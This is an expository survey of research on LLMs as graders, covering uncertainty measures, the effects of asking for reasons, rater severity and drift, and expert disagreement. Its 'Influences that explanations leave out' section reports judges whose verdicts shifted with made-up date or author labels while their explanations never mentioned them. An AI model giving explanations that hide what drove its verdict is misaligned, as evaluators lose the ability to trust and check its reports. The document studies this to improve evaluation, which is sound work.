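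### Sure judges and divided experts

Averaging the confidence of several judges can hide a disagreement. Suppose one judge is 95% sure that an answer should pass, and another is 95% sure that it should fail. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes a common measure that averages each judge's uncertainty, which gives 5% here and makes the case look easy. Averaging the judges' probabilities of a pass instead gives 50%, which correctly marks the case as doubtful.

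A single number can also merge a judge's ignorance with disagreement among experts, as it can for a human grader. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) separates the two by using labels the evaluator already has to fit a small regression, which estimates how far to trust the judge's prediction on each item. When a frontier model judged dice whose bias was known to the researchers, the regression separated the two kinds of uncertainty, but the judge's stated confidence did not predict its actual error. On a language task where people often disagree, collecting new labels for the items where the judge was most ignorant worked better than choosing items by total uncertainty, but no better than a simple rule based on counting labels.

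An evaluator who only needs to decide which verdicts to accept can use confidence scores that aren't calibrated. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human-labelled examples to set a cut-off, so that the error rate among accepted verdicts will very probably stay below a chosen limit. When the judge is too uncertain, it searches the web and tries again, and if it is still too uncertain, a person grades the answer. The limit applies to accepted verdicts as a whole, so the guarantee still holds when the confidence signal is poor, but people have to grade more answers.

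## What does asking for reasons do to the grade?

VERDI can look for doubt in a judge's checks only because the evaluator told the judge to write them down. Evaluators often ask human graders for reasons too. They may do this to improve the grade, to let someone else check it, or to make the grader accountable for it.

| Purpose | When the grader should write the reason | Evidence that it works |
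|---|---|---|
| Improve the grade | Before the grade | Grades move closer to the reference labels |
| Let others check the grade | Before or after | Reviewers catch more wrong grades |
| Hold the grader accountable | Before or after, if the grader expects to have to write it | Careless grades become rarer |

A reason can serve one of these purposes and fail at another. For example, an explanation may help a judge grade better but mislead a reader about what decided the grade.

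### Reasons against one's own answer

People may be overconfident because they look for evidence that supports their answer and neglect the rest. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, tested this with two-option general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. In the first experiment, 68 people answered ten questions normally and gave the probability that each answer was right. On ten more questions, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each option. Writing the reasons improved their calibration, and the remaining overconfidence was mostly in answers they rated at least 90% likely to be right.

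The second experiment tested which kind of reason helps. Two hundred people answered 30 questions normally. For another 30, they chose an answer, wrote one or two reasons, and then stated a probability.

| What people wrote after choosing | People | Effect on calibration |
|---|---|---|
| The best reason for their answer | 66 | None |
| The best reason against it | 66 | Significant improvement |
| One of each | 68 | Slight improvement, not significant |

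Extra effort doesn't explain the benefit, because finding a supporting reason also takes effort. People probably think of supporting reasons anyway. Opposing reasons were harder to produce, and 11 of the 66 people asked to write them wrote mostly supporting ones.

It is less clear why one reason of each kind did so little. Koriat and colleagues noticed that when people wrote both, the opposing reason often only qualified the supporting one. Whether people chose before or after writing their reasons did not seem to matter. Another 44 people wrote a reason for each option before choosing, and their calibration did not improve either, although they may have already decided before writing. In Hsiao's experiment, arguing both sides did not improve the calibration of LLM judges either.

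Writing opposing reasons may lower people's confidence without showing them which answers to doubt. In the first experiment, the stated probability had a correlation of 0.66 with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer, but −0.02 with the strength of the first reason against it. People who had just written a strong objection were no less confident than those who had written a weak one. Writing opposing reasons also doesn't always improve calibration. It didn't help lawyers in a later experiment who listed reasons why they might not achieve their goals in a case.

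### When explaining a preference makes it worse

Koriat and colleagues measured confidence, but analysing reasons can also change the judgement itself. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who only rated the jams. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course, and both approaches moved their choices further from expert opinion.

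Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, who re-created the jam study as a teaching demonstration, suggest that people who don't know why they like something settle on noticeable but irrelevant details. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) add that a reason against the person's first impression may happen to come to mind, and the person then changes their attitude to match it.

Asking for reasons is most likely to affect grades for qualities that people recognise more easily than they can describe, such as humour or a natural tone. A grader who has to justify preferring one story may point to its length or vocabulary, and then start grading on those. The reply about the Moon carries less risk because the grader can name the factual error that lowers its grade. Neither study involved graders of AI outputs, and experts' ratings of jam are a debatable standard for what students should enjoy.

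### Quoting the evidence for a grade

Graders can also support a grade by quoting the material, which takes less introspection. In 2016, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, in *Why Is That Relevant?*, paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to decide whether web pages were relevant to a search. They used 700 pages with known expert labels and collected five grades per page in each of three versions of the task:

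- In the standard version, workers gave only a grade, on a four-point scale from "Definitely Not Relevant" to "Definitely Relevant".
- In the second version, they also copied two or three sentences from the page to support the grade.
- In the third version, one worker gave a grade and a quotation, and four reviewers each saw them and either confirmed or changed the grade.

The table shows accuracy after the researchers reduced the grades to "relevant" and "not relevant". Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several graders, corrected for chance.

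| Version | Smallest team | Five people pooled | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 65% (one worker) | 86% | 0.61 |
| Grade and quotation | 80% (one worker) | 92% | 0.79 |
| Grade, quotation and review | 85% (one worker and one reviewer) | 96% | 0.85 |

The researchers ignored the quotations when they calculated the accuracy of the second version, so the improvement came entirely from asking for them. Asking may have made workers read the pages more carefully. It may also have put off people who wanted to click through quickly, since giving a random grade with a plausible quotation takes about as much work as grading honestly.

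Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, used the 43% of the data they still had to check whether accuracy was higher with quotations because that version attracted more experienced workers. Among workers who had completed at least 20 tasks, accuracy was 63% without quotations and 78.5% with them. Among less experienced workers, it was 61.5% and 74.7%. Experience therefore doesn't explain the gain. Careless workers, experienced or not, could still have avoided the quotation task, because it paid the same five cents for more work.

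The size of the gain is uncertain because the figures are hard to reconcile. With two possible labels, a kappa of 0.79 means that pairs of workers agreed at least about 90% of the time. If each worker was right only 80% of the time, they must have shared most of their errors, and pooling five grades should not have raised accuracy to 92%. Still, the results were better on every measure when workers were asked for quotations.

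Quotations added little time for experienced workers, who averaged 29 seconds per page with a quotation and 27 seconds without, although they were slower on their first tasks. In an earlier study by other researchers, marking supporting passages in film reviews doubled the time trusted annotators needed.

Quotations also made grades easier to check. In the review version, the first worker graded 78% of pages correctly. Reviewers corrected the grades on another 18% and made no correct grade wrong. The total, 96%, matches the whole team's accuracy, so the 18% probably reflects the work of four reviewers together. One reviewer raised accuracy only to 85%.

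Software can also use quotations to filter grades. Discarding grades whose quotations overlapped little with those of other workers raised pooled accuracy from 92% to 96%. But Kutlu and colleagues report that the same filter lowered accuracy in another of their studies, so evaluators should test it before relying on it.

LLM judges can also quote their evidence, and software can confirm that the quotations are real. But the effect of asking for reasons on careless workers will not carry over to LLMs, because a model is not paid or tempted to finish early.

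### How written reasoning narrows a judge's grades

In 2023, Chiang and Lee found that ChatGPT's ratings were closer to human ratings when it explained them than when it gave only a number. Early research like this encouraged evaluators to ask LLM judges for explanations, and the practice became common. However, Chiang and Lee compared only the ratings the model printed.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, also looked at the probabilities behind the printed grade. They tested GPT-4o and three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Prometheus 2 7B) on pairs of answers from RewardBench and MT-Bench. Each judge scored the answers separately from 1 to 9, scored both in one prompt, and named the better one. It did each task with and without first giving a brief explanation.

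The mean grade was more accurate than the printed grade in 92 of 120 cases. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench when the judges scored each answer separately. A tie counts as half right.

| Judge | Printed grade, with explanation | Printed grade, without | Mean grade, with explanation | Mean grade, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 84.0% | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 79.3% |
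| Mistral 7B | 60.4% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3% | 66.0% | 64.6% | 75.2% |

Leaving out the explanation raised the mean grade's accuracy by 6.5 points on average, but the printed grade's by only 1.4. Across both scoring formats and all question sets, the mean grade was more accurate without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases. For GPT-4o, it was more accurate without one in six cases, less accurate in three and tied in one. The evidence against explanations therefore comes mainly from small models.

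Explanations narrow the spread of a judge's probabilities over the grades, which can make replies of different quality tie. Suppose a judge's explanations of the reply about the Moon would lead to a 5 in 60% of runs and a 3 in 40%, and that for a slightly better reply the shares are 90% and 10%. If the judge grades without explaining and its probabilities match these shares, the better reply has the higher mean grade, 4.8 against 4.2. If the judge explains first with its randomness turned off, it writes the favourable explanation for both replies and then puts nearly all its probability on a 5, so they tie even if the evaluator uses the mean.

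The measured spreads fit this account. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers separately, the standard deviation of its probability distribution over scores was about 0.8 points on the nine-point scale without an explanation and 0.3 points with one. When it chose the better of two answers instead, giving an explanation removed nearly all of the spread.

Most of the mean grade's benefit comes from avoiding ties. Without explanations, GPT-4o's printed grades tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs. A tie earns half credit, but the mean grade picked the right winner in 72% of those pairs. This adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points, to accuracy, close to the measured gain of 4.0.

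### Why small judges need reasons to compare answers

Small models did better with an explanation when they had to choose the better of two answers. These figures average the judges' probabilities over both orders of the answers.

| Judge | RewardBench, with explanation | RewardBench, without | MT-Bench, with explanation | MT-Bench, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.6% | 90.5% | 87.3% | 85.9% |
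| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 68.6% | 80.0% | 76.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.9% | 59.1% | 73.5% | 65.5% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 69.7% | 48.8% | 75.4% | 33.4% |

A model that names the better of two answers straight away has to assess and compare them before it writes anything. Wang and colleagues suggest that small models can't do this well, so they gain more from writing out the steps than they lose in detail from their probabilities. Scoring both answers in one prompt seems to supply the missing step. In that format, Prometheus reached 70.8% on RewardBench and 80.9% on MT-Bench without writing an explanation.

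Even with longer lists, GPT-4o ranked answers more accurately without intermediate steps. On a dataset called Nectar, its printed rankings put 86.1% of pairs in the right order when it ranked the answers directly, compared with 82.2% when it first wrote out every pairwise comparison. The right order for Nectar came from GPT-4o's own pairwise verdicts, but direct ranking was also more accurate on two other datasets.

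Wang and colleagues also found that adding up the probabilities from both orders before choosing a winner worked better than choosing a winner in each order and calling a conflict a tie. With Llama on RewardBench, when the judge could also declare a tie, this raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%. A mean grade with a penalty for probability on low grades did better than the plain mean by 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 0.6 for Llama.

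These results may not hold for every way of asking for explanations, because Wang and colleagues used only one explanation prompt for each format and a single run. Averaging the grades from several explained runs might restore the lost spread, though it would take more compute. Many current models don't return token probabilities, so their users can only use the printed grade, which the explanation affected much less.

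### Judges trained to reason

Giving a brief explanation on request differs from the longer reasoning many newer models learn in training, where they can check and revise their work. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared small Qwen 3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters with reasoning mode on and off. The reasoning judges were generally more accurate on RewardBench, even when the non-reasoning judges had rubrics, examples or several attempts. The reasoning judges were also about 6% more consistent when the researchers introduced biases, such as by changing the order of the answers.

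Larger judges benefit less reliably from giving reasons. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed the explanation that judges normally wrote before a verdict and measured how consistent their verdicts were without it. Most judges became less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard ones, Qwen3-30B became much less consistent, but DeepSeek-V3 and a few other strong models stayed about the same or improved slightly. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that more reasoning effort made almost no difference to the accuracy of the 2026 models they tested on exam answers.

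Reasoning helps most when the rubric gives the judge something definite to reason about. *Why Machines Misread Pedagogical Quality* (2026) compared an LLM's ratings of the depth and openness of teaching questions with human ratings. The LLM either rated each question directly or first analysed it against the rubric. With a vague rubric, the analysis improved the depth ratings substantially but the openness ratings only a little. After the researchers rewrote the rubric, agreement on depth was 95.0% with or without the analysis, while the analysis raised agreement on openness to 94.5%. With the vague rubric, reasoning made up for missing decision rules about depth but didn't reveal what the researchers meant by "openness".

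### Reason first or grade first

An LLM judge's reason can affect its grade only if the reason comes first, because the model can't revise a grade it has already written. When the grade comes first, the model writes a reason to fit it. The request for a reason can still affect that grade, because it is part of the prompt. Chiang and Lee tried both orders, and both improved on asking for a number alone.

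Current prompts differ on whether the judge gives its reasons before or after the score. *RepoProbe* (2026), a test of how well models understand software projects, requires the judge to write its rationale before each score, to reduce after-the-fact justification. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) has the judge give a score "followed by a brief justification". A prompt in *BoRP* (2026) tells the judge to formulate a rationale and base the score on it, but the required output starts with the score. A judge without hidden reasoning can't follow that instruction, because it has nowhere to write the rationale first.

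For a reasoning model, the order in which it prints the grade and the reason matters less, because it can work through the answer before printing either. The printed reason is then a summary and may leave out part of that reasoning. Researchers who want to measure the effect of order alone should therefore switch off hidden reasoning.

One method forces a judge to collect its evidence before it states a preference. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, call it Proof-Before-Preference:

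1. The judge writes a short note on each summary for each criterion, and cites passages from the source.
2. The software locks the notes so that the judge can't edit them.
3. The judge scores each criterion using only the locked notes, and the scores determine the ranking.

The test used 1,000 summaries, some written by LLMs and some by older software that extracts sentences. The judge compared pairs of summaries with no labels, true labels of their origin, swapped labels, or an impressive but meaningless badge. Labels and badges changed both the rankings and the explanations. Judges using locked notes were markedly less sensitive to the labels and badges than judges using two other methods, including one where the judge reasoned through the same criteria without locking its notes.

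Tapwal and colleagues also measured whether the explanation moved towards the language of the false label in cases where swapping the labels left the verdict unchanged. Such a change would mislead a reader even when the grade is sound. Even with locking, a label that the judge can see while it takes notes may affect which passages it cites, so evaluators should hide labels wherever they can.

### Influences that explanations leave out

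A judge's explanation may accurately describe an answer's strengths but leave out what decided the verdict. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They gave each text a made-up label, such as "written recently (in 2025)" or "written a long time ago (in 1950)", and then swapped the labels.

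On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled new and the second old, and 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. For Gemini the figures were 58% and 42%. Labels about the author also mattered. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when it was labelled as written by an "expert" and the second as coming from an "unknown source", and 44% of the time when those labels were swapped. Neither judge mentioned a label in any explanation, and both credited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

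Some of the other shifts were only three to five points, too few pairs to establish an effect. The figures are also net changes. Verdicts that moved in opposite directions cancel out, so the labels may have changed more verdicts than the totals suggest. A judge could reasonably prefer a recent answer to a scientific question, but it should then have given the date as a reason.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six models and to labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table gives results for the date labels. "Shift" is how many percentage points a judge's rate of choosing the first text changed when the labels were swapped, and "mentioned" is the share of explanations that referred to the date.

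| Judge | Factual answers: shift | Factual answers: mentioned | Stories: shift | Stories: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on the stories and never mentioned the date. Gemma and Qwen often mentioned it when they compared factual answers, but almost never when they compared stories, although it affected their choices nearly as much. An evaluator who checked Qwen's explanations on factual answers could easily conclude that Qwen mentions such influences, and then miss them in the stories.

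The prompt's design may partly explain how little the judges' reasons mention the label. In both studies the judge had to give its choice before its reason, and the prompt asked why the chosen text was better, which invites comments on the text. An explanation written first might mention the label more often. The models tested are also no longer current.

Explanations reveal some biases but not others. In *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), judges praised answers in their explanations for containing citations, even fake ones, but didn't acknowledge that they were also influenced by whether an answer had been through a round of refinement. Finding nothing suspicious in a judge's explanations is therefore weak evidence that the judge is unbiased. Changing the suspected cue and grading again is a much better test.

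### Convincing explanations for wrong grades

*Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored essays accurately and gave reasons similar in meaning to those of experienced human raters. Such reasons are useful to students who want feedback, but two graders can give similar reasons while responding to different things. The Thai bar-exam grades also showed that well-written reasons can accompany grades that don't make fine distinctions.

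In specialist work, evaluators may learn more from narrow questions than from a general explanation. Szymanski and colleagues asked dietitians, psychologists and LLM judges to explain their choices and to compare particular aspects of each pair of answers. For example, dietitians and LLM judges chose the answer that discussed allergens more accurately, while psychologists and LLM judges chose the one that showed a better understanding of the patient's feelings. Agreement between experts and LLM judges varied by aspect, and an evaluator can use such results to decide which aspects to leave to the experts. An LLM judge's explanation is a poorer guide because it may omit an aspect that the expert considered decisive. In this study, the explanation may not have affected the LLM judge's choice either, since that choice was the answer to which the judge assigned the higher probability.

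People can also find reasoning thorough when its conclusion is wrong. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators rated LLMs' reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Across 60 outputs, ratings of how comprehensive the reasoning was had a correlation of only 0.08 with whether the predicted outcome was correct. Most ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5, which makes a correlation harder to detect, and the models were predicting court decisions, not grading. Still, the result gives evaluators little reason to treat a thorough explanation as evidence that a verdict is correct.

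A judge's explanation may also make people accept a wrong grade. A judge that defends its own grade presents a one-sided case, like the single advisers who made people more confident but no more accurate. But McDonnell and colleagues' reviewers corrected most of the wrong grades they saw, even though each came with supporting evidence. That evidence was short quotations chosen by other people, which the reviewers could compare with the original page. A fluent explanation from a model may be harder to resist, especially for a reader who doesn't know enough to check it.

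Researchers could directly test whether explanations help by showing people a mixture of right and wrong grades from an LLM judge, with explanations for only half of the participants. If explanations help, the people who see them should reject more of the wrong grades without rejecting more of the right ones. If they accept more of both, the explanations are only making the judge more persuasive. Until evaluators have such results for their own judge, they can reduce this risk by having reviewers record their own grade before seeing the judge's grade and reasons.

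## How do human and LLM graders use the same scale differently?

Two graders using the same scale and rubric can still differ in consistent ways. Researchers who study exam marking call these differences rater effects. Four matter most here.

| Rater effect | What the grader does | Example on a scale from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (the opposite of leniency) | Grades lower than the reference label warrants | Experts give 2, 3 and 4, and the grader gives 1, 2 and 3 |
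| Halo | Lets one impression colour every criterion | The wrong cause in the reply about the Moon also lowers its grade for clarity |
| Restricted spread | Uses only part of the scale | Experts give 1, 3 and 5, and the grader gives 2, 3 and 4 |
| Drift | Becomes harsher or more lenient over time, or from one model version to the next | The same answers average 3.4 in May and 2.9 in June |

Correlation misses both severity and restricted spread, since it is a perfect 1 in both examples.

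### Separating severity from quality

Suppose Ana gives answer 1 a 4 and answer 2 a 3, while Ben gives answer 2 a 2 and answer 3 a 3. Ben was one point harsher than Ana on answer 2, which they both graded. If he is always one point harsher, his 3 is equivalent to her 4, and answers 1 and 3 are equally good even though answer 1 got the higher score.

A many-facet Rasch model makes this kind of adjustment for many graders, answers and criteria at once. It treats each grade as the result of several separate influences, called facets:

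$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}}=\text{quality}_n-\text{severity}_j-\text{difficulty}_d-\text{step}_k$$

Here $P_k$ is the probability that grader *j* gives answer *n* the grade *k* on criterion *d*, and the last term describes how hard it is to get from grade *k* − 1 to grade *k*. Software finds the values that best fit all the grades together. Severity is measured in logits. Where a neutral grader is equally likely to give a 3 or a 4, a grader with a severity of 1 logit would choose the 4 over the 3 27% of the time.

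The model requires graders to grade some of the same answers, as Ana and Ben did with answer 2. It measures severity relative to a zero point that the analyst chooses, so it can't detect when every grader is too harsh by the same amount. It also assumes that a grader is equally harsh on every answer, which is often untrue.

### An audit of LLM essay graders

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) used this model and plain averages to examine 12 LLM judges from the Claude, Nova, Llama and Qwen families as if they were exam markers. Each judge graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam three times, on five criteria worth 1,000 points in total. Eleven of them also graded 1,400 English school essays that two trained people had already graded independently. Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and analyses before collecting data,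 although the proof of the date comes from the author's own records.

These are seven of the results for the Brazilian essays.

| Judge | Average difference from the human score | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
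| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3, and the most severe, Sonnet 4.6, were 219 points apart, but all 12 correlations were between 0.47 and 0.56. In the Rasch model, the two judges' severities were −0.38 and 2.34 logits. Where a neutral grader is equally likely to give either of two neighbouring grades, Llama 3.3 would give the higher one 59% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 only 9%. Such differences matter most at a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed by the human score but failed by Nova Lite's.

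The human scores came from essay-correction websites that give no details about their graders, so the zero point is uncertain, but this doesn't affect the gap between the LLM judges. On the English essays, the average grades of the two trained people differed by at most 1% of the scale, while those of the eleven LLM judges differed by 15% to 33%. Eleven graders will usually span a wider range than two, but the standard deviation, which allows for this, was also 8 to 15 times as large for the judges. However, the people had trained for this exam and the judges had only a prompt, so untrained people might differ more than these two did.

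How harshly an LLM judge graded one task poorly predicted how harshly it graded another. Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest of the 11 judges on the Brazilian essays but the sixth harshest on the English ones. Llama 3.3 was lenient on the Brazilian essays, but it graded the English ones lower than humans did, by an average of 19% of the scale. Rewording the rubric hardly changed the order of the judges in Portuguese but changed it considerably in English.

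Sunkavalli also tested whether correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with people, using a kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. The result was null. The largest reversal between two judges was 0.029, while random corrections could produce reversals of up to 0.107, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

The judges also seemed to use a narrower range of scores than people. They averaged 62 points above the human score on the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays and 216 below it on the strongest fifth. Part of this pattern is a statistical artifact. Some essays were in the bottom fifth only because a person had graded them unusually harshly, and almost any other grader would score those higher. For the English essays, Sunkavalli avoided this problem by using one person's grades to sort the essays and comparing the judges with the other person's.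 The judges' range was still narrower on two of the four essay sets, but not on the third, and it was wider on the fourth.

### Drift between model versions

The audit included five pairs of older and newer models. In all five pairs, the change in severity on the Brazilian essays was too large to be due to chance.

| Change of judge | Change in average score | Change in kappa with human scores (90% interval) |
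|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

An evaluator who moved from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 halfway through a long study would record a fall of 133 points even if the essays were no worse. One Sonnet update made the judge more lenient and the next made it much harsher, so the direction of the change was unpredictable. All the models ran on one cloud platform, so changes to its software may have contributed.

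The second null finding concerned Sunkavalli's prediction that an update would change a judge's severity without changing its agreement with people. Agreement changed clearly in four of the five pairs. Evaluators who monitor agreement may therefore notice an update, but they won't learn whether the judge became harsher or more lenient. Comparing the two versions' average grades on the same essays is more informative. With 20 essays, this method detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, but the fifth, the 19-point change, needed about 100.

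Evaluators should save these grades before they need them, because the model may become unavailable. The provider withdrew access to Sonnet 4 during the audit, after the model had graded the Brazilian essays but before it could grade the English ones.

### An unresolved result on halo

The halo effect is hard to measure because good writers tend to do well on every criterion, so even an unbiased grader's scores will correlate. Sunkavalli therefore used the Rasch model to predict each grade, then measured whether the differences between the actual and predicted grades correlated across criteria. A judge that scores an essay higher than the Rasch model predicts on grammar, argument and structure may be letting one overall impression influence all three scores.

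The pre-registered analysis compared LLM judges' grades on the Brazilian essays with people's grades on two sets of English essays. The average correlation was 0.26 for the judges and 0.15 for the people, a difference just large enough to meet the threshold for greater halo in the judges. When Sunkavalli then had the judges grade the English essays on the same criteria as the people, the result reversed.

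| English essays | LLM judges (median) | The two trained people |
|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second set | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The second comparison is fairer, but it was not part of the original plan. The human figures also rose, from 0.00–0.26 in the first analysis to 0.36–0.59 in the second, because the second fitted one model to people and judges together. Sunkavalli leaves open whether judges or people show more halo.

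Evaluators can reduce halo by having LLM judges score each criterion in a separate call. When six of the cheaper judges did this, their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Separate calls also avoid the order effects that Xu and colleagues found.

### From essays to AI outputs

Evaluators of AI systems can copy the audit's design, which cost about $460 in model fees. Several LLM judges grade the same answers, people grade some of those answers too, and the average differences show how severe each judge is. The audit's figures are less likely to apply elsewhere, since even a change of language or rubric altered them. The judges also had to answer in at most 100 tokens, which left almost no room for reasoning, and none came from OpenAI or Google.

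Differences in severity do occur with AI outputs, as Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test on exam answers showed. An AI answer can be fluent and wrong in ways that a student essay seldom is, so a judge's severity on essays may be a poor guide to how it grades confident factual errors.

### Reluctance to give low grades

Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, asked GPT-5-mini to rate how well the heads of about 500 large American companies had performed in 2024. On an ordinary five-point scale, it gave about 60% of them the middle grade, "Meets Expectations". The researchers then told the model to give a 1 to the worst 20%, a 2 to the next 20%, and so on. Only 0.2% of the company heads, or about one person, got a 1, and 3.4% got a 2.

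Uncertainty could explain why grades cluster in the middle, but not why they are too high. The average was 3.57, but following the instruction would have given 3.0. Rating five people in one prompt raised the share of 1s to only 0.8% and also raised the average.

Human managers also avoid the bottom of the scale. In the company records that Rilke and Sliwka reviewed, managers rarely used the lowest two of five grades. The researchers suggest that LLMs learn this habit from human writing, which seldom describes leaders in very negative terms.

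GPT-5-mini did better when it had clearer evidence. When it rated job applications in groups of five, it put about 20% in each category, as instructed. But GPT-5-mini had written the applications itself, to five specified levels of quality, so it may have found the differences unusually easy to recognise.

A third experiment compared GPT-5-mini with people who had the same information. Workers had typed out the text in 100 distorted images spread over ten pages. Supervisors saw the result of one page and estimated the percentage correct across all ten. When supervisors knew that a higher rating would earn the worker a bigger bonus, they rated the same result almost 10 points higher. The bonus made no difference to GPT-5-mini's estimates. They were also closer to the truth than the supervisors', by about 9 points on average without a bonus and 13 with one.

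This experiment also shows that a narrow spread of ratings can be correct. GPT-5-mini rated a worker who scored 30% on the visible page at about 36%, partway towards the overall average of 42.5%. One page is a small sample, so a very low score is partly bad luck, and the best estimate is closer to the average.

### Length as a cue

Human and LLM graders may also respond to different features of an answer. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) collected 2,500 responses from 25 LLMs. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored every response for verbosity and other qualities, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. Across the 25 models, the correlation between average word count and rated verbosity was 0.87 for the LLM judges and 0.44 for the people.

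The gap probably exaggerates how differently people and LLM judges treat length. The human averages were much noisier, with an estimated reliability of 0.31, where 1 is perfect. Averages this noisy can't correlate with anything much above √0.31, or 0.56. Correcting for the noise raises the human correlation from 0.44 to about 0.79. The uncorrected figure is also imprecise because it is based on only 25 models, and its 95% interval runs from 0.08 to 0.73.

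Length is a reasonable clue to verbosity, but it can mislead a judge about other qualities. Szymanski and colleagues found that GPT-4 often equated more detail with greater clarity in its explanations, while dietitians and psychologists preferred short, plain advice. Some psychologists worried that too much information could overwhelm a patient.

### Judging research proposals

Expert work often has no verified answer, so researchers use how often experts agree with each other as the benchmark for an LLM judge. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) did this for AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Four experienced researchers from a pool of ten scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

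The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. The reference label for each pair is the preference of one researcher who had strong confidence after the discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart. To estimate human performance, Baig and colleagues took a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with that researcher. The proposal with the higher score matched the label 77% of the time, and 83% of the time on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

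This human benchmark depends heavily on which pairs the test includes. The table shows how often researchers agreed about proposals for the same question before applying the requirement for a two-point gap.

| Verdicts | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Strong confidence only | 59% | 68% |

Discussion didn't improve agreement overall. It seemed to help only when researchers were very confident, and with about 70 comparisons at each stage, even that improvement could be due to chance. Across all comparisons, the experts agreed about as often as they would have by guessing.

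The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the label on 60% of pairs. This is weak evidence of skill, because the best of 19 models guessing at random would also match about 60% on average. Fable 5's improvement with more reasoning is better evidence. Its match rate rose from 48% to 60% when it compared proposals and from 46% to 58% when it scored them separately.

Fable 5 did much better when the proposals answered different questions, matching 69% of those 74 labels. If that figure comes from the same runs as the 60%, the model was right on only about 4 of the other 18 pairs. Baig and colleagues found that models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered its question, although the rubric told graders not to. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

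Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test of judgement, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The test has only 92 pairs, so each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, and the test can't rank the models reliably.

Both people and models might grade better with more resources. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter objected that the experts had only about ten minutes per proposal, while Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. The labels record which proposals researchers preferred, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which lead to better research.

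### Human mistakes and limited expertise

Recordings of the discussions in TASTE show why experts disagreed. In 17% of disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, accounted for 23%, and different views about what makes a proposal valuable for 21%. More careful reading or a better choice of expert could therefore have prevented at least a quarter of the disagreements.

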